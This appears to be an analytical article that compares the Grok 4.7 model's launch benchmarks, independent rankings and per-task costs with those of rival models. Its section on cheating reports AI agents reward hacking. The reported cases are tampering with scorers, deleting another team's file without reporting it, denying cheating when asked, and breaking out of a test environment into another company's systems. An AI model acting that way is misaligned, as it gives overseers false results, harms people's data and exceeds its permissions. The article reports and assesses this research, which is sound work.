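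Excluding near-ties, Grok 4.7 has four fairly clear wins over OpenAI's summer flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and one clear loss, in medicine. Against Anthropic's best model, Fable 5.1, it has two clear wins and three clear losses. That puts it ahead of Sol and behind Fable, at least on the tests SpaceXAI chose.

Grok 4.7's most striking lead is in legal work, where it scored nearly three times as high as Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1's score is oddly low, well below the 11.3% that SpaceXAI listed in August on the same benchmark for Fable 5, the generally weaker model it replaced. The two results may come from different set-ups, because SpaceXAI marked the August one "with fallback", apparently meaning that another model could take over, and the September one has no such label. Grok 4.7 would still lead comfortably if Fable 5.1 had matched Fable 5's score.

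### What "strong at coding" can mean

Three of the seven tests involve programming, and Grok 4.7 does much better on some than on others.

Grok 4.7 does best on DeepSWE, where the job is well defined. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and has kept the solutions out of the public projects, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A hand-written program checks whether the finished code behaves as requested, whatever approach the model took. The public leaderboard uses the same simple harness for every model, according to the benchmark's page on Harbor, a site that hosts such tests. A developer's own tools therefore give its model no advantage there.

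The leaderboard runs each model through the tasks four times, for 452 attempts in all. With that many attempts, chance alone could easily move a score by two points. It is fair to call Grok 4.7 level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 on this kind of work, and the order of the three is close to arbitrary.

On CursorBench, Grok 4.7 trails Fable 5.1 by 5.5 points. The benchmark requires a model to work out what the programmer wants before doing it. Cursor made this harder in version 4.0 by adding long problems that involve investigating code, understanding the user's intent and keeping to a design. Fable 5.1's lead doesn't depend on its most expensive setting. On medium effort it scored 46.8%, about the same as Grok 4.7 on xhigh.

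The gap is widest on Terminal-Bench, where a model may work for up to eight hours on one task. Grok 4.7's score is equivalent to finishing about 25 of the 66 tasks, compared with 38 for Fable 5.1 and 13 for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI weighted its training toward long jobs like these, and that seems to have worked, since the new model gained most here. The tasks include science, security and media work as well as software, so the gap is not only in coding.

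"Strong at coding" is therefore a reasonable description of Grok 4.7 if it means that the model roughly matches or beats GPT-5.6 Sol and can keep up with Fable 5.1 on a clearly specified change. The description would be misleading if it led customers to expect the best available results on vague requests or on jobs that last for hours. SpaceXAI published no coding score for GPT-6 Astra, so the table can't show which model leads in programming.

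### Unequal effort settings

SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.7 on xhigh effort and both rivals on max. The highest Grok 4.7 setting on Cursor's leaderboard is xhigh, so each company's newest model in the table appears at or near its best. That is a sensible way to compare what the models can do, but a poor guide to what customers get on the cheaper settings that many of them will use.

The comparison with Grok 4.6 is less even. SpaceXAI listed the older model on the high effort setting, although it had already published some results for it on xhigh. On EEBench, Grok 4.6 scored 53.0% on high and 60.0% on xhigh. The new model's gain in electrical engineering is 11 points in the launch table but only four with both models on xhigh, so most of the apparent improvement came from the higher effort setting.

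The effect is smaller in coding. Cursor's leaderboard lists Grok 4.6 at 41.4% on xhigh, so Grok 4.7 gained 4.9 points on CursorBench instead of the 5.9 in the table. On DeepSWE, both models ran on high and Grok 4.7 scored 5.8 points higher. Grok 4.7 is the better model, but its lead varies by test and is sometimes much smaller than the table implies.

DeepSWE is also the only test for which SpaceXAI reported Grok 4.7 at a different setting from the rest. The company marked the score with an asterisk but gave no reason. It may have also run the test on xhigh and reported the better result, or it may never have run it on xhigh, in which case the score could understate the model's performance. Grok 4.6 gained 1.1 points on DeepSWE from the higher setting in August, and a similar gain would have brought Grok 4.7 to about 72%, just short of GPT-5.6 Sol.

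Reporters can mix up settings too. Deutscher took an average cost of $4.69 per task from the launch material. That matches Cursor's figure for Grok 4.7 on the high setting, where it scored 43.9%. The 46.3% in the main table came from a setting that cost more.

### How to read the GDPval chart

Below the table, SpaceXAI published a bar chart of results on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI devised. Fable 5.1 scored 1,735, Grok 4.7 1,695, Grok 4.6 1,605 and GPT-6 Astra 1,542. To produce these Elo scores, judges pick the better of two models' work on the same task, and a statistical procedure finds the ratings that best fit all the choices.

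On the usual scale, the formula for Grok 4.7 against a rival is:

Expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − Grok's rating) / 400))

Fable 5.1 is rated 40 points above Grok 4.7, so Grok's expected win rate against it is about 44%. Astra is rated 153 points below Grok, so Grok's expected win rate against it is about 71%. These rates come from the formula 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus Grok's. Two models with equal ratings would each be expected to win half the time, and a model with a 400-point lead would be expected to win ten times for every loss.

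The deficit against Fable 5.1 is therefore small. If judges compared the two models' work on 100 tasks, they would probably prefer Fable's on about 56. Many users would struggle to notice this difference in daily work.

GDPval ratings are meaningful only relative to others on the same scale. In August, SpaceXAI listed Grok 4.6 at 1,753. The September chart put it 148 points lower at the same high effort setting. Artificial Analysis, which produced the August ratings, fixes its scale by giving one reference model a set number of points, and the scale had evidently shifted by September. Comparing Grok 4.7's 1,695 with the August figure would therefore wrongly suggest that the new model was worse than the old one.

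For the same reason, bars that start at zero are a bad way to draw Elo scores. Astra's bar is 89% as long as Fable 5.1's, so the two look similar, but the formula gives Fable an expected win rate of about 75%.

The chart is also weak evidence that Grok 4.7 is better than Astra in general, because a model can apparently rate highly on GDPval without being the most capable overall. By the same formula, Grok 4.6 would beat Astra about 59% of the time, even though Astra tied for first place on the Intelligence Index when it came out. Perhaps Astra is relatively poor at producing finished documents, or the judges prefer Grok's style. Winning a comparison also doesn't mean that the work was good, since both drafts may have been bad.

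AA-Briefcase also uses Elo scores, and Grok 4.7's rating there implies a win rate of about 47% against Fable 5.1 and 73% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversions are rougher, because Artificial Analysis's rating combines how many factual requirements the work meets, how good the analysis is and how professional it looks. The test's 91 tasks come from only four business scenarios, so a model that happens to suit one of them could gain a fair amount.

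### The choice of rivals and tests

The most obvious omission from the main table is GPT-6 Astra. SpaceXAI charted Astra's results on three tests, and two of them, AA-Briefcase and EEBench, are also in the main table, so the company could have added a column for Astra with at least two scores.

That column would have left Grok 4.7 with one first place instead of two, because Astra beat it on EEBench. A reader who looked only at the table, without clicking through the charts, would have wrongly believed that Grok 4.7 led in electrical engineering.

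There may be an innocent reason why Astra has no CursorBench score. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to Techzine's *OpenAI withdraws models from Cursor following acquisition by SpaceX*, Cursor could keep its existing OpenAI models until the end date but would not get new ones. Astra came out six days after the notice, and Cursor's leaderboard has no GPT-6 models. This doesn't explain why SpaceXAI kept Astra's scores on other tests out of the table.

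Claude Opus 5 has no column either, although Musk had said a week earlier that Grok 4.7 would roughly match it. SpaceXAI did plot it in the CursorBench chart. Most of the missing scores were published elsewhere. Opus 5 scored 46.6% on CursorBench, virtually tied with Grok 4.7. In the August model card, it scored 74.0% on DeepSWE, three points above Grok 4.7's September score, but 61.6% on EEBench and 11.7% on the Harvey test, both below Grok's scores.

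These comparisons should be fairly sound, because Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had the same scores on EEBench and the Harvey test in August and September. The comparisons fit Musk's forecast except on Terminal-Bench, where Opus 5 was far ahead by Anthropic's own figures.

SpaceXAI also chose which tests to include. Its August model card had covered many more, including SWE-Marathon, which tests models on software projects that can take several hours and millions of tokens. Grok 4.6 scored 31.9% on it, against 50.0% for Opus 5 and 42.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI left the test out of the launch table for Grok 4.7, though it would have been a natural one to show again for a model trained on many-hour problems.

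But SpaceXAI also left out three tests on which Grok 4.6 had come first: OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about workplace documents, and two tests of 3D design. A launch table has room for only a few rows, but a company that picks seven tests from a much longer list can influence the result even if it reports every score accurately. The individual results are therefore more informative than the count of wins and losses.

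### Who made and ran the tests

CursorBench has the clearest conflict of interest. SpaceX owns Cursor, which wrote the test and published the scores. Cursor also says it trained Grok 4.7, one of the models tested, jointly with SpaceXAI. *CursorBench* (2026), from the model directory LLMReference, notes that outsiders can't repeat the test to check the results.

An earlier model, Grok 4.5, did benefit from this closeness. In July, Cursor disclosed that a copy of its code had accidentally ended up in the model's training data and given it an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor could not determine how large. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company therefore left the benchmark out of its results and removed the data for future models.

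Grok 4.7 has a new base model, so this particular problem should be gone if Cursor did what it said. It is less certain that the problem is gone from Grok 4.6, because SpaceXAI built that model on Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.6 kept some of the advantage, the table would understate how much Grok 4.7 improved in coding.

Grok 4.5 could still have an advantage on the benchmark, even if it never saw the test questions. Cursor trained it on trillions of tokens of data from its users' work, and the benchmark's tasks come from real Cursor sessions, so the training data would reflect the same user habits and tool behavior. Whether this is unfair depends on the customer. Someone who works in Cursor would benefit from that training too, while someone who uses another editor should expect less benefit.

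There are also good reasons to take the CursorBench scores seriously. Cursor makes money by offering many companies' models, so it needs to know which ones work. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about how Cursor tested Fable 5, called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" for this reason. The argument is weaker now that SpaceX owns Cursor and OpenAI is withdrawing its models, but the praise is notable because it came from a rival. LLMReference had recorded the same scores for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 10 September, eleven days before the launch, so SpaceXAI didn't adjust them to suit its new model.

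Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 on Cursor's benchmark at launch, and Cursor has since ranked many newer models above Grok, including several from Anthropic. A company that wanted to use the benchmark to promote Grok would presumably have ranked it higher. A small bias is still possible, and Cursor itself warns that small differences in scores may not be statistically meaningful. Any bias would probably have helped Grok, so its 4.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol deserves more caution than its loss to Fable 5.1.

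The other six tests came from outside SpaceX, which is the strongest point in the table's favour. SpaceXAI said in its August model card that outside bodies also ran several of them for Grok 4.6. Datacurve ran DeepSWE, Atopile ran EEBench, Artificial Analysis ran AA-Briefcase and Vals AI ran the Harvey benchmark. BriefTea was therefore wrong to caution that the EEBench figures came from the company's own testing, at least for Grok 4.6's score of 53.0%. SpaceXAI did not say in the launch table who ran the tests for Grok 4.7, so the origin of those scores is less clear.

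EEBench has a different weakness. Atopile ran each model in its maker's own harness, including Grok 4.6 in SpaceXAI's Grok Build, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 39.4% could partly reflect a harness poorly suited to designing circuits.

Some of the tests are run or funded in ways that give Grok no obvious advantage. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using several families to reduce the risk that models favour their own. Any remaining favouritism would help Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since no Grok model is on the panel. SpaceX's AI business gave Terminal-Bench grants for its leaderboard runs, but so did OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI devised HealthBench Professional, and SpaceXAI included it even though Grok 4.7 lost to both rivals.

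SpaceXAI's own figures show at least one other model scoring higher than Grok 4.7 on five of the seven tests. The company described Grok 4.7 fairly modestly, as "highly competitive in its class" and comparable to other frontier models in office work. Those descriptions fit the figures better than the claim that Grok had beaten its best rivals.

The company's safety claims are harder to assess. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.7 was the safest model on HackerBench v0.3, a test of risky and malicious cybersecurity requests, and that it let through only 3.3% of the risky prompts that could serve either attack or defence. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own benchmark, and the company gave no rival scores beside the 3.3% figure, so readers of the announcement could not check the ranking.

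## Where independent tests ranked it

Grok 4.7 trailed its rivals by more in independent tests than in SpaceXAI's launch table. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* of 30 October, based on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Grok 4.7 scored 35 at high effort, 34 at xhigh and 31 at low. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59.

Counting each model once, at its best effort setting, Grok 4.7 came 13th on the leaderboard. Its best row was only 32nd out of 83 because the leaderboard gives each setting its own row, and several rivals take up four or five rows each. Ranked by best model, SpaceXAI came sixth among companies, behind Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi.

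Several of the twelve models ahead of Grok 4.7 came out after it, which partly explains its rank. But Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were already on sale when Grok 4.7 launched, and both scored far higher. The table shows how these models and some newer ones did on low effort and on their best setting.

| Model | Low effort | Best setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 58 | 23 |
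| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 | 54 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 50 | 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 31 | 35 | 4 |

Fable 5.1 and Astra scored higher on low effort than Grok 4.7 did on any setting, so Grok's lower scores here can't be due to unequal effort settings, which complicate comparisons in SpaceXAI's own table.

Grok 4.7 also gained much less from higher effort settings than the others. On low effort it was only four points behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and six ahead of Sonnet 5.5. On the best settings it was about 20 points behind all three. The xhigh setting, which SpaceXAI used for most of its launch results, scored no higher than the high setting. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* page listed both at 35, so the one-point difference in October probably meant little.

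Grok 4.7 beat the best models that anyone could download at the end of October. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32. A third, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 30, so it did not tie with Grok 4.7 on version 5, although it came within a point of Grok on low effort.

### What version 5 measures

Artificial Analysis calculates the Index by multiplying a model's result on each test by a fixed weight and adding up the products. Its *Grok 4.6* page lists that model's result on every test, so the older Grok can serve as a worked example. The last column shows the best result Artificial Analysis reported for any model when it introduced version 5 on 27 October.

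| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Grok 4.6 | Points added | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 1,538 (Elo) | 7.8 | 1,812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 67.0% | 3.4 | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 17.2% | 0.9 | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 19.8% | 3.0 | 46% |
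| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long command-line tasks | 10% | 17.2% | 1.7 | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | 15% | 2.9% | 0.4 | 63% |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | 40.0% | 4.0 | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% | 46.2% | 4.6 | |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 5% | 60.3% | 3.0 | |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | 21.5% | 2.2 | 68% |

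The points add up to 31, which is Grok 4.6's published score. The AA-Briefcase result is an Elo score, so Artificial Analysis first converts it to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. This turns 1,538 into 51.9%, and 15% of that is 7.8 points.

Most of the tests have strict scoring rules. Cognition's FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and one serious fault reduces the score to zero. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a rule during a task scores zero for that task, even if it reaches the goal.

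Grok 4.6 did worst on Terminal-Bench-Science, where its score was equivalent to completing about two of the 70 tasks, while Opus 5.5 scored 59%. That test accounts for more than eight of the 27 points between the two models on the Index. HLE-Diamond and FrontierCode account for about four or five points each.

A customer who wants a model for software or office work might reasonably ignore the science tests. Without them, Grok 4.6 would average about 35 and Opus 5.5 about 57, so the gap would shrink by only five points.

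Another limit is that the Index mostly uses English text. Artificial Analysis also runs many of the longer tasks in Stirrup rather than in SpaceXAI's own tools, so Grok 4.7 could do better in those tools than the Index suggests.

### Why Grok 4.6 fell from 61 to 31

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Index in August and 31 on the copy of its page from 6 December. Artificial Analysis changed the tests three times in between, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

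Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, with ten tests, on 7 September. It tested Grok 4.7 with a revision of that version, 4.3.2, according to Digital Matters. Version 5 then dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode (a coding test) and AA-LCR (a test of reasoning over long texts).

Like the harder version of Terminal-Bench, HLE-Diamond lowered Grok 4.6's overall score. Grok 4.6 scored 21.5% on it, compared with 44.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of difficult academic questions that it refined and replaced. Removing AA-LCR, on which Grok 4.6 had scored 81.0%, and GDPval-AA, on which it had done well, also lowered the overall score.

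Harder tests also spread the models' scores further apart. On version 4.3, the best open-weights (downloadable) model was three points behind the leader. On version 5 the gap was twelve points, although Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weights before its developer had released it for download. A 20-point gap on version 5 is therefore not ten times as serious as the two points that separated Grok 4.6 from the leader in August.

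Rankings are safer to compare than points, but changing the weights can alter them too. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale.

### What improved in Grok 4.7

On version 5, Grok 4.7 scored four points higher than Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's launch figures and early reports of independent tests roughly indicate where the gain came from.

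The largest share of the gain probably came from Terminal-Bench 4.0. SpaceXAI reported 38.0% for Grok 4.7, and Artificial Analysis measured 17.2% for Grok 4.6, a difference worth about two points on the Index. (SpaceXAI had listed Grok 4.6 at 20.3%, so its figures may be slightly high.) The higher rating on AA-Briefcase would add another 0.9 points.

AA-Omniscience would add about 0.6. Cross reported that Grok 4.7 answered 47% of the test's questions correctly, barely more than Grok 4.6, and had a hallucination rate of 29%. Artificial Analysis puts Grok 4.6's hallucination rate at about 40%. The two rates probably come from slightly different versions of the test, but Artificial Analysis found that the revision changed most scores very little. Grok 4.7 was apparently about as accurate as Grok 4.6 but less likely to make up an answer.

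Together these gains would lift the score from 30.9 to about 34.5, close to the 35 that Artificial Analysis published. The other six tests, which make up 60% of the Index, would then have added at most about one point between them. This estimate combines figures from different testers, and a loss on one test could hide a gain on another. Still, it suggests that SpaceXAI improved Grok's reliability and its performance on long tasks much more than its science or general knowledge.

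If the whole remaining point came from the coding test FrontierCode, Grok 4.7 would score about 26% on it, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5 and 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The real figure could be higher if Grok 4.7 did worse than Grok 4.6 on other tests, but only an unusual combination of results would put Grok 4.7 near the top in coding.

### The standing from October to December

When version 5 came out on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, with Opus 5.5 first on 58 and GPT-6 Astra second on 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth on 50. Three days later, the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place.

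Grok 4.7's score barely changed over the following weeks, but its position got worse. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* of 23 November put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 65 and Grok 4.7 at 35, a gap of 30 points, up from 24. By then the list had one row per model, and sixteen models scored higher than Grok. Tencent's Hy4 tied with it.

Alibaba had also overtaken SpaceXAI. Its Qwen3.8 Max had been a point behind Grok 4.7 in October, but its new Qwen4 Max scored 43. SpaceXAI was now seventh among companies at best.

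On 6 December, Artificial Analysis was still recommending Grok 4.7 as the newer alternative to Grok 4.6. It gave a median score of 43 for models with an average price above $1 per million tokens. Grok 4.7 belongs in that group because it has the same token prices as Grok 4.6, and its score of 35 was eight points below the median. However, some models in the group cost far more per token than Grok.

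### How often the model cheated

A high score is less useful if the model cheated to get it. The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the scoring rule without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

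Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, at 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even if Grok 4.7 always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, 25 scenarios would be enough to distinguish a cheating rate of about one in two from one in 25. Age is not a good explanation either, because Opus 5.5 came out within days of Grok 4.7, although GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were about two months newer.

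The result matters particularly for Grok 4.7 because SpaceXAI designed it to work for hours without supervision. Tampering with a test is much easier for a person to miss when the model does it during an eight-hour job than in a short program the person reads line by line. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reported the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. InternetUA mentions some support from Anthropic, whose researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

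The 50.9% is not a forecast for everyday use, though. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and keeps them private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't judge how typical they are. Customers whose tasks offer fewer shortcuts should see less cheating.

A low rate on this test also doesn't mean that a model is honest everywhere. In July, before Grok 4.7 existed, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most denied it when asked. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test.

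Gray Swan's result also doesn't show that Grok 4.7 earned its Intelligence Index score by cheating. Grok 4.6 scored 67% on AutomationBench-AA, eleven points below the best model. That benchmark gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a rule, so the score is some evidence that Grok models can follow explicit rules, although Grok 4.7 may behave differently.

### "Second place" and "third" against the rankings

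Decrypt's description of SpaceXAI as in "second place" among companies was out of date. It matched the Intelligence Index in August, but Fable 5.1 and Astra tied for first in early September, so Grok 4.7 would have had to beat one of them for SpaceXAI to be second. On version 5 of the index, Grok 4.7 scored 15 points less than Fable 5.1 and 22 less than Astra. A different set of tests would have to produce very different scores to put it ahead of either.

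Third among companies is more plausible for launch day, but Meta, with Muse Spark 1.3, was a serious competitor for that position.

Musk made a narrower claim, that Grok 4.7 ranked third in agentic coding, and Cursor's benchmark supports it. At launch, only two Anthropic models scored higher on that benchmark, Fable 5.1 and, by a small margin, Opus 5, so Decrypt and Musk could be describing the same ranking. But SpaceX owns Cursor, and the ranking leaves out Astra, which scored 42% on FrontierCode in October.

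## Whether the model was cheap to use

Grok 4.7's token prices were low, and most of the favourable coverage relied on them. But on one set of independent tests, it cost more per finished task than rivals whose token prices were several times higher.

### Half of which price

Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. SpaceXAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, so "half the price" is exactly right for input but understates the gap on output. It understates both gaps with Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $10 and $50.

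The price gap with Sol had been wider a month earlier. OpenAI cut Sol's prices from $5 and $30 on 21 August, nine days after Grok 4.6 came out, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers. The lower price was a promotion that would last at least until 21 November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

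SpaceXAI's launch table left out a third price, the discounted rate for repeated (cached) input. Grok 4.7 is more expensive than Sol here, at $0.50 per million tokens compared with $0.40.

The speed promised in the other half of the slogan, "twice as fast", costs extra. The fast variant costs $4 for input, the same as Sol, and $12 for output, 60% of Sol's price. The standard version was probably no faster than Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Sol at 65 tokens per second and Grok 4.6 at 59, and SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.7 runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6. A customer could therefore pay half of Sol's input price or perhaps get double its speed, but not both.

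### One job at different prices

The earlier example of 500,000 tokens read and 50,000 written, in short requests with no caching, costs $1.30 on Grok 4.7, $3.00 on Sol and $7.50 on Fable 5.1. If Grok writes twice as many tokens as the others, its cost rises only to $1.60.

This example makes Grok look better than it would in agentic work, because it leaves out the text that software resends, and the model rereads, at every step. When Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 through version 5 of its Intelligence Index, the model read 4.55 billion tokens and wrote 79.9 million, a ratio of about 57 to one, compared with ten to one in the example.

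If the same job also rereads 2.5 million tokens at the cached rate, the ratio becomes 60 to one. The table shows the cost with and without this rereading, using rates from *Coding Models Index*, a dated price list for programmers, and from the developers' own price lists.

| Model | Input / cached input / output, per million tokens | No rereading | With rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $1 / $50 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
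| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $0.40 / $20 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2 / $0.50 / $6 | $1.30 | $2.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $1.50 | $1.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 / $0.26 / $4.40 | $0.92 | $1.57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 / $0.15 / $4.25 | $0.84 | $1.21 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | $0.435 / $0.0036 / $0.87 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak hours) | $0.30 / $0.006 / $1.20 | $0.21 | $0.23 |

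Rereading nearly doubles the cost on Grok but adds only a third on Sol. With rereading included, GPT-6.1 Sol becomes cheaper than Grok 4.7, which came out eight days earlier. OpenAI charges 25% extra for text when it first goes into the cache, which would add $0.50 to the last figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same surcharge applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, the job would cost $2.00, still less than on Grok.

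The table compares the models as if they all succeeded and needed the same number of tokens and steps. It also covers only short requests, and long ones change the comparison.

### Long prompts

Digital Matters explains that the doubled rates for prompts above 200,000 tokens apply to the whole request, including cached input, not just the part above the threshold. Sol has a similar surcharge, but it starts at 272,000 tokens and raises the output rate by only 50%.

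Between those two thresholds, Grok loses most of its price advantage. A request with 250,000 tokens of new input and 10,000 of output costs $1.12 on Grok and $1.20 on Sol. A typical step late in a long job, with 250,000 tokens already cached and only 1,000 of output, costs about $0.26 on Grok and $0.12 on Sol. Above 272,000 tokens, Grok is again much cheaper for new input.

A chat or a short document stays far below the threshold for the surcharge. Large coding jobs are more exposed. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote of the identical surcharge on Grok 4.5 that "big-repo agentic work lives in the higher tier" (a repo is a project's store of code). Developers can avoid the surcharge by splitting a job into smaller requests or having the software summarise earlier steps, though a summary may omit details needed later.

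### What a task cost in tests

Before Grok 4.7 existed, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued for judging models by cost per task, as Franzen did on launch day. Artificial Analysis measures this by recording the cost of running each model on the tasks in its Index.

The figures below come from version 4.3 of the Index, which was current when Grok 4.7 came out. Those for Grok 4.7 come from Digital Matters, which cited Artificial Analysis. Digital Matters said that Grok 4.7 cost about 47% more than Grok 4.6 at the default setting, which is high effort for both, and the high-effort cost is calculated from that. The token count is an estimate based on its report that Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as much. The other figures are from Artificial Analysis's own pages, which confirm the $1.86 for Grok 4.6.

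| Model and effort | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | $7.63 | 78,000 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | $3.74 | about 75,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | $3.26 | 27,000 |
| Grok 4.7, high | about $2.73 | |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | $2.32 | 38,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $1.99 | 29,000 |
| Grok 4.6, high | $1.86 | 36,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | $1.18 | 20,000 |

In this table, the "half the price" claim is true only against Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 on xhigh cost 88% more per task than Sol on max. It also cost 15% more than Astra, although Astra's output tokens are more than eight times as expensive. Artificial Analysis measured Astra on low effort at $0.82 per task, less than a third of Grok 4.7's cost at its default setting. Even on low effort, Astra outscored every setting of Grok in the October ranking.

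At OpenAI's rates before the August price cut, Sol would have cost about $2.50 to $3.00 per task. That is still less than Grok 4.7 cost on xhigh and close to what it cost on high, so the price cut doesn't explain the result.

Digital Matters attributed Grok's higher cost to the extra output, but at $6 per million tokens, output can explain only a small part of it. About 75,000 output tokens cost $0.45 at the standard rate, out of a total of $3.74. Writing twice as much as Grok 4.6 added perhaps $0.23 per task, while the total rose by $1.42 with both models on xhigh. Most of the increase must have come from input. Grok 4.7 probably takes more steps, or carries more text from one step to the next, and that text is billed again at each step. This would fit with SpaceXAI having trained the model to work for longer and check its results.

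For Fable 5.1, by contrast, output is about half the cost. Grok's largest discount therefore applies to the smallest part of its bill.

### How Grok lost its price advantage

Grok's reputation for low cost was accurate in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Grok 4.5 at $0.31 and about 14,000 output tokens per task. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Sol at $1.04 and Fable 5 at $2.75, so Grok cost less than a third as much as Sol. In August, Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 compared with $2.03 for Claude Opus 5, according to Botmonster Tech's *Grok 4.6 undercuts Claude and GPT and still keeps pace* (2026), a post on a small technology blog.

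Like the scores, the dollar amounts are comparable only within one version of the Index. Grok 4.6's cost more than doubled between August and September, although its token prices didn't change. The ratio between two models' costs in the same version is more informative. With each model at the highest setting listed, Grok cost 30% as much as Sol in July and 188% as much in September, while Grok's headline token prices stayed the same.

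Part of that change happened before Grok 4.7, though a reporter couldn't have seen it from the price list alone. In September, Sol on xhigh matched Grok 4.6's score of 44 for $1.18, while Grok on high cost $1.86.

OpenAI then halved its input and output prices with GPT-6 Sol, which would have brought the cost per task to roughly $1 if the model used about as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The coding exception

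On CursorBench, by contrast, Deutscher reported that Grok 4.7 cost $4.69 per task, less than Sol or Fable 5.1. The effort settings favoured Grok, which ran on high while both rivals ran on max. But on the Index, Grok on high still cost more than Sol on max, so effort settings alone can't explain why the order reversed on CursorBench.

The tasks and the harness are more likely reasons, since Cursor helped train Grok 4.7 and a model may take fewer unnecessary steps with tools it was trained on. Earlier figures also suggest that Grok is cheap to run in its maker's own software. In July, Grok 4.5 cost $2.59 per task in Grok Build on the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis's separate ranking of models used in programming tools.

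By September, Astra cost $7.09 per task on that ranking. Based on Artificial Analysis's percentages, Sol cost about $6, Opus 5 about $10 and Fable 5.1 about $12. These figures come from a different date than Grok 4.5's, so they don't give a reliable ratio, but they make it plausible that Grok 4.7 saves money for programmers who use Cursor or Grok Build. The Index result is a better guide for people who run it in other software, particularly for office work or research.

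### Cheaper Chinese models

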